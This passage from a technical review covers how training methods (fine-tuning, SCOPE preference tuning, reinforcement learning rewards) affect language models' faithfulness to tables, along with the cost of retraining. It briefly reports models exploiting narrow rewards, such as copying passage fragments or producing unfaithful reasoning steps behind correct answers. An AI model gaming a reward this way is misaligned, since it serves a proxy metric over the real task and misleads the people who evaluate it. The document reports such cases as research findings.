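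On 11 summarization datasets unlike the training data, the token-level version had the best average factuality of all the methods tested. The whole-summary version did not bring similar gains, and shorter summaries did not explain the difference. The token-level version also did best in a translation test on new data. These results are better evidence for fine-grained labels than the WikiBio comparison, because the two versions share a design and differ mainly in the level of the label, though neither summarization nor translation starts from a table.

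When Huang and colleagues assigned the token labels at random as a control, Llama and Gemma models became much less factual than with the real labels, as expected. Qwen3-8B still improved on its untrained version, so part of its gain cannot come from the information in the labels. Li and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, and their method would need the same check on another model family.

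## Does further training make large language models more faithful to their input?

Further training can make a model more or less faithful, depending on what the training rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its reference texts, even where the input does not support them. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning can reward it for keeping to the input, without adding parts to the network or tags to the input. Most of the evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and much of it from tasks other than data-to-text.

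### What fine-tuning on references teaches

Fine-tuning a large language model uses the same loss as training a small network from scratch, so the large model also learns to imitate unsupported content.

Take again a dataset in which, for tables without a nationality, 30% of the references give one anyway. If the model adds one with probability p, its average loss on that choice is

−0.3 × log p − 0.7 × log(1 − p)

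When 30% of the references add a nationality, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, for a model that adds one with probability p = 0.3. A model with p = 0.01 has a loss of 1.39, so fine-tuning on these references would raise its p toward 0.3. A larger model may match the 30% rate more exactly, but minimizing the loss would not bring it below that rate.

Neither a larger model nor more training data improved faithfulness much in *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025). After fine-tuning on ToTTo, Llama 2 had an NLI score of 46.4 out of 100 with 7 billion parameters and 46.6 with 13 billion, while Mistral, with 7 billion, scored 46.7. On the validation set, the smaller Llama 2 scored 45.6 after training on half of the examples and 46.0 after training on all of them.

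ToTTo's references are mostly clean, so divergence cannot explain all of these errors. Duong and colleagues blame interference from patterns that the model learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to prevent this because it trains the model only on texts to imitate, with no examples of what to avoid.

### History: reconstruction losses and PARENT rewards

Researchers changed the training objective well before they had large language models to fine-tune. In 2017, *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* added a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to predict the database records from the decoder's internal states. The loss is high if, for example, a player's score can't be recovered from those states. Chen and colleagues tried a similar loss that averages −log P over the four fields of each planned record. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle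 Training* (2023) used a later form of the idea. One model turns data into text, another turns text into data, and each learns to recover the other's input. Annotators found fewer factual errors, hallucinations and omissions than with fully supervised training, though the text was not consistently more fluent.

Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation*, objected that reconstruction conflicts with content selection. A good basketball report leaves out most of the box score, and nobody can rebuild the missing records from it. They used reinforcement learning instead. For each table, their network writes one text by sampling and another by always taking the most probable token. The reward is

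r = PARENT(sampled text) − PARENT(most-probable-token text)

and the loss is −r times the log-probability of the sampled text. If the sampled text scores 0.60 and the other 0.55, training makes the sampled text more probable. If it scores 0.50, training makes it less probable. The ordinary loss stays in the mixture, to keep the network from raising its score with unreadable text. On WikiBio, a recurrent network with copying improved from 78.70 to 80.01 in PARENT precision and from 45.16 to 46.60 in recall. These gains are modest, and they are on the metric that supplied the reward. A network could also still earn reward by guessing "british" correctly, since PARENT credits any match with the reference.

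### SCOPE: training against unfaithful texts

Duong and colleagues' method, also called SCOPE, gives the model unfaithful texts to avoid. It first splits the training data in half and fine-tunes a pretrained model on one half in the ordinary way. The resulting model can do the task but still makes mistakes.

For each input in the other half, the method then generates an unfaithful text to pair with the human reference. It chooses one of two models at random to generate each token. With probability α, it uses the original pretrained model, which receives only the words written so far. Otherwise, it uses the fine-tuned model, which also receives the input.

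One ToTTo table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as governor number 76 of South Carolina, taking office on December 1, 1874. With α at 0.5, the mixture generated "7th Governor of South Carolina from December 18, 1974". It also described him as a U.S. Representative and a Democrat, neither of which is in the table. The text is fluent and about the right person, but its errors come from patterns the pretrained model falls back on when it has no data. Generating such text requires no human labels or separate tool for finding names or numbers.

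The last stage is preference tuning on these pairs, with the reference as the preferred text. Let x be the input, y the reference and y⁻ the unfaithful text. P is the model being trained, and P₀ is a fixed copy of the model from the first stage. The margin m measures how far training has moved the two texts apart:

m = log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)] − log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)]

The loss for one pair is

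−log σ(β × m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference tuning. Duong and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, P and P₀ are the same model, so m = 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If the margin rises to 10, σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss falls to 0.313. The model could reach that margin on an unfaithful text of 20 tokens by lowering the probability of each token by about 39% on average, without changing the probability of the reference text.

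β determines how soon the loss becomes too small to change the model much. With β = 1, a margin of 10 gives a loss of only 0.00005, so the model stays close to where it started. On ToTTo's validation set, the NLI score was 49.2 with β at 0.1, 46.2 at 1 and 45.8 at 5, compared with 46.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

#### Too little noise and too much

When α is 0, the fine-tuned model generates every token of the "unfaithful" text, and the text may contain no errors. In the Chamberlain example, the text correctly called him the 76th governor of South Carolina. Preference tuning on such a text would train the model to avoid a good sentence.

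The loss makes this worse because it depends only on the difference in log-probability between the two texts. The margin is 10 whether the unfaithful text loses 10 units and the reference none, or the unfaithful text loses 15 and the reference 5. When the two texts are very similar, it is hard to make one less probable without affecting the other. Duong and colleagues found that at low α both became less probable during training, and the model began to repeat itself. BLEU dropped sharply, and the NLI score also fell.

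With α at 0.8, the sentence generated from the Chamberlain table was about an object discovered by a Japanese amateur astronomer. The model can reject such a text without comparing any details with the table, so the margin m grows quickly. The push on the margin is β × (1 − σ(βm)), which falls from 0.05 at m = 0 to 0.0007 at m = 50. These easy pairs soon stop changing the model, so its scores return to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

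Preference tuning teaches a model whatever distinguishes the preferred texts from the others, which may not be faithfulness. In *Polaris*, Cai, Phan and Doan (2026) used DPO to train a model to describe tables for a search engine. For each table, they paired the best and worst of three descriptions, judged by how well they matched relevant search queries. The complete system improved search on most of their six datasets, but nothing in the ranking of descriptions penalized false ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem, that the preferred text in a pair is not always the more factual one. It labels each text as factual or not.

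#### Results on data-to-text

Duong and colleagues compared SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on the full training data. Besides ToTTo, E2E and WebNLG they used FeTaQA, in which the model answers a question about a Wikipedia table in a full sentence. The NLI score here is the lowest of all the entailment probabilities for a text, so either an omission or a hallucination can pull it down. PARENT recall here counts only the table's content, not the reference's. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

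| Dataset | Training | NLI score | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | Fine-tuning | 46.42 | 80.55 | – |
| ToTTo | SCOPE | 51.88 | 86.11 | – |
| E2E | Fine-tuning | 92.62 | 86.41 | 41.81 |
| E2E | SCOPE | 94.64 | 87.21 | 38.70 |
| FeTaQA | Fine-tuning | 39.06 | 78.68 | 39.72 |
| FeTaQA | SCOPE | 42.97 | 83.40 | 38.96 |
| WebNLG | Fine-tuning | 79.36 | 79.19 | 48.37 |
| WebNLG | SCOPE | 83.42 | 85.95 | 48.16 |

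PARENT recall rose along with the NLI score on every dataset, so the model did not become more faithful by leaving facts out. In the same comparison, three methods that change only decoding moved the NLI scores by less than a point.

The larger Llama 2 gained even more on ToTTo, from 46.56 to 54.27, but its score on E2E fell from 93.39 to 91.61, a statistically significant drop by the paper's own test (p = 0.01). Duong and colleagues do not explain the drop, which came with a slight rise in PARENT recall on E2E. Across the three models and four datasets, the NLI score rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only seven of the increases were statistically significant. For Mistral, only the gain on ToTTo was significant.

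BLEU fell in most of the comparisons, by as much as four points for the larger Llama 2 on FeTaQA. Duong and colleagues suggest that the models depart from the wording of the references without becoming less fluent. This is plausible at these noise levels, but their annotators judged only faithfulness, so they have no human ratings of fluency to support it.

Five annotators each compared 25 pairs of ToTTo texts from the smaller Llama 2, one written after training with SCOPE and one after ordinary fine-tuning. They judged the SCOPE text more faithful in 50 of the 125 pairs (40.0%) and the other text in 19 (15.2%), and called the remaining 56 (44.8%) ties. The gap between wins and losses is hard to attribute to luck. A tie could mean that both texts had errors, so the test does not show how many SCOPE texts were faithful. GPT-4's judgments on ToTTo were similar, with 35.0% wins and 17.7% losses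 for SCOPE.

SCOPE always treats the reference as the better text, even when the reference contains unsupported facts. This matters less for the four data-to-text datasets, which are much cleaner than WikiBio. On XSum, whose news summaries often go beyond their articles, SCOPE still raised AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports the output, from 56.3 to 65.1, possibly because the pretrained model's guesses resemble the additions that careless writers make, so training against these guesses also discourages such additions. But ROUGE fell from 34.9 to 27.6, and Duong and colleagues observed that the model tended to quote the article directly.

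The gains also depend on the starting model. When Duong and colleagues applied SCOPE to a version of Llama 2 trained to follow general instructions but not specialized for ToTTo, the NLI score rose only from 35.9 to 37.8. The average score on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed (49.4 without SCOPE and 49.6 with it).

*TrueBrief* (2026) suggests that preference training may help larger models less. It trained summarizers to prefer human summaries over copies in which a program had altered names or added outside information. This clearly helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as models grew. SCOPE's gains did not shrink consistently with size. The larger Llama 2 gained more than the smaller one on ToTTo and WebNLG but less on FeTaQA and E2E. Larger models may seldom make the mistakes that a program inserts,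 and if so, SCOPE would benefit from using the model itself to produce its unfaithful text. No experiment here compares the two kinds of unfaithful text directly.

### When fine-tuning lowered faithfulness

SCOPE's baseline had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether that fine-tuning helped or hurt. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The model, LLaDA, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over many steps, using the context on both sides of each gap, rather than writing from left to right.

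They fine-tuned it on 5,000 ToTTo examples with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model stored at low numerical precision. They tested the original and fine-tuned models on 500 other examples, with zero to ten worked examples in the prompt. An NLI model estimated the probability that each output followed from the table.

| Worked examples in the prompt | BLEU, untuned | BLEU, QLoRA | Entailment, untuned | Entailment, QLoRA |
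|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 12.09 | 0.781 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 24.15 | 0.630 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 23.28 | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 23.91 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 21.99 | 0.565 | 0.552 |

With one worked example, entailment fell from 0.630 to 0.355, and the average probability of a contradiction rose from 0.013 to 0.068. The fine-tuned model also had its highest BLEU there, so someone who chose a configuration by BLEU would have chosen the least faithful one. (The paper's full results print 0.623 for the untuned model, a difference too small to matter.)

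The fall with one worked example is by far the largest of the five. With five examples, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the untuned one, and with ten the two were almost equal. The table therefore shows that fine-tuning did not improve faithfulness and sometimes reduced it a great deal, but not that it always reduces it.

Merimi and colleagues also read 30 outputs from each version, generated from prompts with three worked examples. They judged 47% of the untuned model's outputs faithful (about 14 texts) and 27% of the fine-tuned model's (about 8). A difference of six texts could be chance, though it is consistent with the entailment scores at that setting. The most common change was a substituted name or other entity, which rose from 23% of outputs to 40%.

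Adding worked examples to the untuned model's prompt nearly doubled BLEU, but entailment fell from 0.781 to 0.516 at five examples, without any change to the model's weights. The examples were references from ToTTo, so including references in the prompt seems to have affected the model's output in some of the same ways as training on them does.

Some of these errors probably come from how the data was prepared. Merimi and colleagues kept only the highlighted cells, leaving out the Wikipedia page title, which often supplies the person's name in full ToTTo inputs. One input gives the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, but no actor. Its reference says that Alma Jodorowsky played the role. The untuned model named Maisie Williams, and the fine-tuned model named Colin Hanks. Without the title, references that were faithful become divergent, and fine-tuning on them teaches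 the model to name an actor whether or not the input has one.

The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. They differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | SCOPE | LLaDA study |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | The same model without fine-tuning |
| Training | Fine-tuning, then preference tuning | QLoRA fine-tuning on references for one pass |
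| ToTTo training data | The training set, in two halves | 5,000 examples |
| Input | Table with page and section titles | Highlighted cells only |
| Type of model | Writes from left to right | Fills in a masked sequence |
| Entailment score | Penalizes omissions and hallucinations | Penalizes hallucinations only |

Fine-tuning may lower faithfulness, and SCOPE may then recover some or all of the loss. Testing this would require scoring the same model on the same inputs in three versions, untuned, fine-tuned and trained with SCOPE. Neither study includes all three.

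### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same input and favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO doesn't need a reference text if a program or another model can score the responses, so in principle it can avoid imitation.

The main result on table-to-text comes from *Reasoning-Table* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on ToTTo. BLEU was 13.92 before training, 16.30 after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.71 after reinforcement learning. It reached 28.39 when the model was first fine-tuned on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning. These gains are large, but a text earned the reward for its content if its BLEU against the reference passed a threshold, so the training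 still favoured resemblance to the reference. BLEU is also the only score reported for ToTTo. Since LLaDA's BLEU rose while its entailment fell, these results do not establish that the Qwen model became more faithful.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, built a reward that depends on the supplied text. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, in the same subject-relation-object form as WebNLG's inputs. For each fact, GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question whose answer was the object. Some passages contained a deliberately false fact, so a model could answer correctly only by following the passage instead of its own knowledge. This produced 10,000 training examples without human annotation.

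The model has to write its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It earns one point if the short answer is exactly right and another for following the format. To score the long answer, the method asks the model the question again with the long answer in place of the passage. The long answer earns a point if the model still gets the right short answer. This is close to a reconstruction loss applied to a single fact, and it has a similar gap, since a long answer that contains the right fact along with an invented one can earn the full reward.

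Even so, the method, called CANOE, raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 57.4 to 73.6 across 11 tasks, none of them data-to-text. For the three tasks with longer outputs, the table shows the percentage of outputs in which a separate checking model found every statement supported.

| Llama 3 version | News summaries (XSum) | Text simplification (WikiLarge) | Long answers (CLAPNQ) |
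|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.2 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the 10,000 examples | 62.2 | 74.2 | 55.3 |
| SCOPE, trained on XSum | 70.3 | 80.3 | 59.8 |
| CANOE | 74.4 | 84.4 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning and CANOE's reinforcement learning used the same 10,000 examples, but fine-tuning lowered all three scores and CANOE raised them. The comparison is not entirely fair to fine-tuning, because the examples had short answers and the tests required long ones. It still supports the view that the training objective matters as well as the data. The table also includes an independent test of SCOPE, in which training on XSum improved results on all three tasks, though only slightly for long answers.

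A poorly chosen reward can do more harm than fine-tuning. When Si and colleagues rewarded only correct short answers, the model learned to copy fragments of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's average rating of the model's longer outputs fell to 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model and 79.7 for CANOE. The checking model could no longer measure faithfulness properly, because a copied fragment is always supported by the passage. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that, in small models that reason before answering, rewarding only the final answer increased the number of unfaithful reasoning steps behind correct answers. Its method reduces them by scoring individual steps.

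Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, trained a separate model to find unsupported passages and used its verdicts as the reward. A response with no flagged text scores 1. Otherwise its score is minus the flagged share of its length, so a 200-character response with 20 flagged characters gets −0.1. A response can also earn a reward for good writing, but only if the model flags nothing. The table shows the results for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters:

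| Training | Summaries with hallucinations (%) | Creative writing score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Rewarding faithfulness alone nearly eliminated the detected hallucinations, but the summaries became shorter and the model got much worse at other tasks. HARPO kept most of the reduction in hallucinations without that loss. Part of its advantage came from the order of the training data, which started as mostly creative writing and gradually shifted toward faithfulness. With a constant mixture of the two, the hallucination rate was 4.09%.

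The fall from 7.34% to 1.08% is probably overstated, because the model that supplied the reward also counted the hallucinations, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

The detector might also need more training before anyone used it for data-to-text. Yu and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people have marked the unsupported passages. They had trained it on the collection's summaries and answers but not on its data-to-text outputs. It caught 77.2% of the data-to-text outputs that contained hallucinations, down from 86.1% before the training. It also raised fewer false alarms, but as a source of rewards it would treat more unfaithful descriptions of data as faithful.

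## What does it cost to change a model that is already in use?

Every method described so far requires training a model, and several require redesigning it first. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, argue that these requirements often make such methods impractical for existing models. They object to architectural changes, such as the multi-branch decoder, and to acquiring additional data, such as the cleaned version of RotoWire. They add that control tags keep the architecture the same but still require training a new language model.

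One alternative to retraining is to add a critic, a separate classifier that checks candidate words during generation. This leaves the model unchanged, but the critic needs training on each dataset and slows generation.

The seriousness of the objection depends on who controls the model. A team that trained its own network has the code, the weights and the training data, so it can change anything if it has the time, whereas a team that rents a model from a provider can change only what the provider allows.

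### Tags and confident decoding

Filippova raises a similar objection to confident decoding, saying that the changes it requires "may not always be implementable", and proposes control tags as a method that leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged.

Lango and Dušek are right that the model has to learn what the tags mean, but an existing model can learn this through fine-tuning, as Rashkin and colleagues showed with GPT-2 and T5. The labels also take little work to produce. A short program can calculate word overlap. Filippova's other noise score needs two networks, but a team with a working system already has one and only needs to add the language model that never sees the table. Filippova's reply is therefore a good one for anyone able to train the model.

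Confident decoding is much harder to add to an existing system. Tian and colleagues defined its score only for recurrent networks with attention, so a team with a transformer would first have to solve the research problem of measuring how much each word depends on the table. A team with a suitable network would still have to change its attention mechanism and train a second language model alongside it.

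The details are also easy to get wrong. The second language model uses the attention scores, so training it could alter them, and Tian and colleagues had to block this effect. Without the block, most attention scores in their early experiments fell below 0.5, which is lower than words supported by the table normally score. An engineer who missed this detail would probably end up with scores that are too low for supported words.

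### Adding branches to an existing decoder

Rebuffel and colleagues write that their multi-branch design fits "seamlessly" into current approaches and works with any type of decoder. The encoder, the attention and the copy mechanism can indeed stay. There is even an obvious way to begin with an existing network, which is to make all three branches copies of its trained decoder. The branch weights add up to 1, so mixing three identical states gives back the same state:

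0.4 × d + 0.1 × d + 0.5 × d = d

The enlarged network would therefore produce exactly the same text as the old one, and further training on labelled words could then make the branches differ. Rebuffel and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so we don't know whether this shortcut works.

The design fits large language models less well. Most of them have no separate encoder, so a second decoder would be a second copy of nearly the whole model. With three branches, a model of 7 billion weights would grow to about 21 billion. At two bytes per weight, just storing them would take 42 gigabytes of memory instead of 14. All three branches would also have to process every token.

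Creating the labels also takes more work than "seamlessly" suggests. Rebuffel and colleagues needed a parser, rules for dividing sentences, and a BERT model they had fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. They chose the threshold for counting a word as supported by comparing the labels with human judgments, though other thresholds were about as accurate. A team working in another language would need a tagger and a parser for that language, and probably new rules.

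### Adapters

A more recent reply is that retraining has become cheap, because one can train an adapter instead of the whole model. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W. Training changes only A and B. Permanently adding B × A to W after training lets the model run as fast as before.

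According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less than full fine-tuning and needs less training data, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality because it adjusts every weight.

However, training an adapter can make a model less faithful, because the adapter learns whatever its training rewards. The adapter that Merimi and colleagues trained on ToTTo references lowered entailment in most of their settings, while the one that Huang, Carvalho and colleagues trained with token labels made summaries more factual. Adapters reduce the number of parameters a team has to train, but the team still has to find suitable training data and a suitable objective.

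### The costs of each method

The table compares what each method demands of a team that already has a working model. The last row is the critic, for comparison.

| Method | Change of structure | Retraining | Extra models or labels | Settings to tune per dataset | Access needed | Slower generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy mechanism | Copying component | Yes | None | None of its own | Weights and code | Hardly |
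| Content planning | Planner, sometimes a selection gate | Yes | Plans extracted from the references | Rules for extracting plans | Weights and code | Yes, plans as well as writes |
| Confident decoding | New attention and confidence score | Yes, with eight samples per reference | Second language model | Threshold for null tokens, reward for length | Weights and code | Yes, runs the second model |
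| Control tags | None | Yes | Noise scores, and for one kind a language model | None with five equal classes | Permission to fine-tune | No |
| Multi-branch decoder | Two more decoders | Yes | Tagger, parser and word labels | Label threshold, branch weights | Weights and code | Yes, runs three decoders |
| SCOPE | None | Yes, in two stages | Generated unfaithful texts | Noise level α | Weights | No |
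| Cleaned references | None | Yes | Annotators or an inference model | Entailment threshold | Permission to fine-tune | No |
| Critic | None | Only of the critic | Classifier and made-up errors | Weight of the critic | Next-token probabilities | Yes |

Control tags and cleaned references are the only methods here that work through a provider's ordinary fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads pairs of inputs and outputs. A tag is text at the start of the input, so it needs no special support from the provider. SCOPE also leaves the model's structure unchanged, but it produces its unfaithful texts by mixing two models token by token, which few customers of a hosted model could do.

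### How much computing does retraining take?

A common rule estimates the arithmetic of training as

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

Take a model with 7 billion weights and the 120,761 training examples of ToTTo. Assume that each example has 150 tokens, including both the table cells and the sentence, and that training goes through the data three times:

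tokens = 120,761 × 150 × 3 ≈ 54.3 million

operations = 6 × 7 billion × 54.3 million ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Duong and colleagues used an Nvidia A100. If that chip sustained 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak, it would finish the run in about 18,300 seconds, or roughly five hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $10.

This result depends on the assumed length of 150 tokens. Real inputs can be much longer. Duong and colleagues, for example, had to replace the classifier in their version of Lango and Dušek's critic because the written-out data were too long for it. Examples of 1,500 tokens would take ten times as long, about 50 hours, which is still not long for a company that depends on the system.

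Memory is a tighter limit than time. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, which hold the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, but the A100s that Duong and colleagues used have 80 gigabytes each. A team would have to divide the model among several accelerators or use a method that needs less memory.

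LoRA mainly saves memory, because it stores the extra numbers needed for training only for the adapter. The fixed weights still take up 14 gigabytes. LoRA saves less time, because the model still has to run forward and pass the error back through every layer. It skips only the calculation of changes to the fixed weights, about two of the six operations, so the five hours would become about three and a half.

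SCOPE doesn't have to take more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 2, its first stage is one pass over half the data. If the second stage is a single pass over the other half, the total is equivalent to about 2.2 passes over the full data, including generating the unfaithful texts and scoring each pair with the fixed copy, compared with three passes for ordinary fine-tuning in the same paper. Trying three values of α requires repeating only the second stage and raises the total to 5.5 passes, or a little over nine hours.

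Preparing the data and testing the result take people's time and cost far more than computing. When computing costs tens of dollars, it can hardly make these methods impractical.

### What clean references cost

In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) say that ToTTo and the cleaned RotoWire both took significant manual effort to produce. Rebuffel and colleagues make a similar complaint about repairing datasets like RotoWire, and add that the repair methods do not transfer easily to other subjects.

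If an annotator needed two minutes for each ToTTo training example, which is probably too little for all the steps involved, the whole set would take about 4,000 hours. At £9.50 an hour, the rate Obaid ul Islam and colleagues paid the people who rated their outputs, the annotation would cost about £38,000, thousands of times as much as the five-hour training run.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tried to automate the cleaning. Their models summarize charts from the underlying data. Of 50 human-written references they sampled, 20 contained information that was not in the chart. To test whether such additions cause hallucination, they took a clean, hand-made dataset and inserted sentences written by GPT-2 into its summaries. A T5 model trained on the clean version produced no hallucinations in 50 outputs, while one trained on the altered version produced them in 27.

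Their cleaning method splits each reference into sentences, uses an NLI model to score how strongly the chart's data entail each one, and deletes any sentence that scores below 0.3. The method works only moderately well. The researchers checked 100 cleaned summaries and found that 31 had been filtered incorrectly. One likely reason is that the NLI model was trained on ordinary prose, while its input here was a list of labels and numbers.

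Even so, the cleaned references made a large difference:

| Measure | Original references | Cleaned references |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with hallucinations, researchers' count | 18 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outside information, according to raters (%) | 38 | 17 |
| Correct values, according to raters (%) | 56 | 76 |
| Informativeness (out of 5) | 3.80 | 3.60 |

The drop in informativeness was not statistically significant, but the model wrote shorter summaries after cleaning, and 28% of them were a single sentence. The method deletes unsupported sentences from the training texts without replacing them, so the model learns from shorter texts.

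Sometimes the input needs repair more than the references do. An earlier format for the same charts omitted the title, which often identifies what the numbers are about. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues added it and retrained T5, an automatic contradiction score fell from 67.8 to 23.5. This required no annotation because the titles were already available. A team should probably look for missing inputs like this before paying anyone to edit references.

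### Testing every new version

Automatic scores can fail to show the improvement from changing a model. In the chart study, cleaning the references raised BLEU from 33.9 to 34.2 but lowered ROUGE from 44.8 to 43.7, so the scores alone gave little reason to adopt the new model. The drop in hallucinations became clear only when people read the summaries.

Such tests need a lot of text. Suppose a team wants to know whether retraining has cut the share of unfaithful sentences from 20% to 13%, about the improvement that confident decoding achieved on WikiBio. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sentences needed from each version is about

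7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.20 − 0.13)² ≈ 440

Two versions of the model produce 880 sentences in total. If three people each spend a minute rating every sentence, the test takes 44 hours of work, and the team has to repeat at least half of it for every later version.

Published evaluations are on a similar scale. Rebuffel and colleagues' main WikiBio evaluation covered 300 tables with four texts each. Before it, three experts rated 50 sentences to test their agreement, which was about 75%. A language model can do some of the rating, as GPT-4 did for Duong and colleagues, whose human annotators gave similar verdicts on ToTTo. Somebody still has to check that the model's ratings match people's ratings on the team's own data.

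Choosing settings adds more rounds of testing, though most can use automatic scores. Duong and colleagues selected α separately for three models on seven datasets. Lango and Dušek's critic avoids retraining the model, but its weight still has to be tuned. When Duong and colleagues applied it to the same models and datasets, the best weight varied from 0.01 to 0.75. Lango and Dušek had used 0.25 on one dataset and 1 on the other.

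### Abilities that the model loses

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so the model can get worse at those tasks, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting matters a great deal if the same language model also answers customers' questions, but hardly at all for a small network that only writes restaurant descriptions.

When Duong and colleagues trained Llama 2 on general instructions, SCOPE and ordinary fine-tuning gave nearly the same average on five general tests. The separate scores differ a little more:

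| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 47.61 | 47.27 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 56.50 | 57.07 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 41.06 | 39.75 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 30.72 | 31.95 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 70.96 | 71.98 |

The SCOPE version did slightly worse on the test that depends most on stored knowledge and slightly better on three others. This is reassuring about preference tuning, but it is little evidence about fine-tuning as a whole, because both versions had been fine-tuned and the table has no scores for the model before fine-tuning. The training data were also general instructions, so the model was less likely to lose general skills than it would be after three passes over only tables.

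Yu and colleagues tested a model before and after training and found that rewarding faithfulness alone cut its general score by more than half. Their full method, which also rewards good writing, avoided that loss. A team can therefore avoid this kind of forgetting, but only if it measures it and has suitable data to mix in.

Adapters are a simpler way to protect against forgetting. If a team keeps the adapter separate from the fixed weights, it can switch the adapter on for data-to-text requests and use the unchanged original model for everything else. Forgetting can still affect the data-to-text requests, for example if they also require arithmetic or translation.

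### When the provider withdraws the model

The provider of a hosted model decides whether it can be retrained and how long the retrained model will work. The prices are modest. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the following rates in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of training on the 54.3 million tokens of the ToTTo example at these rates.

| Model | Training | Input, original / fine-tuned | Output, original / fine-tuned | ToTTo example |
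|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.00 | 2.00 / 3.00 | 8.00 / 12.00 | About $1,360 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.00 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 1.60 / 3.20 | About $270 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 1.20 | About $160 |

A fine-tuned model also costs more to run, twice as much for GPT-4.1 mini. If each text takes 120 input tokens and 30 output tokens, the extra running cost adds up to the price of training after about 2.8 million texts. Newer models have also become cheaper. On the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna without fine-tuning cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, much less than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini.

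These prices will soon be of little use, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with the versions that customers have fine-tuned. Some customers may be able to keep a model running by paying for dedicated capacity.

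OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o on August 20, 2024 (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024), so even a customer who fine-tuned the model that day will have had less than two and a half years of use from it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but with the fine-tuning service closed, customers will not be able to repeat their training on it. They will have to rely on prompts and outside checks, or move to another provider.

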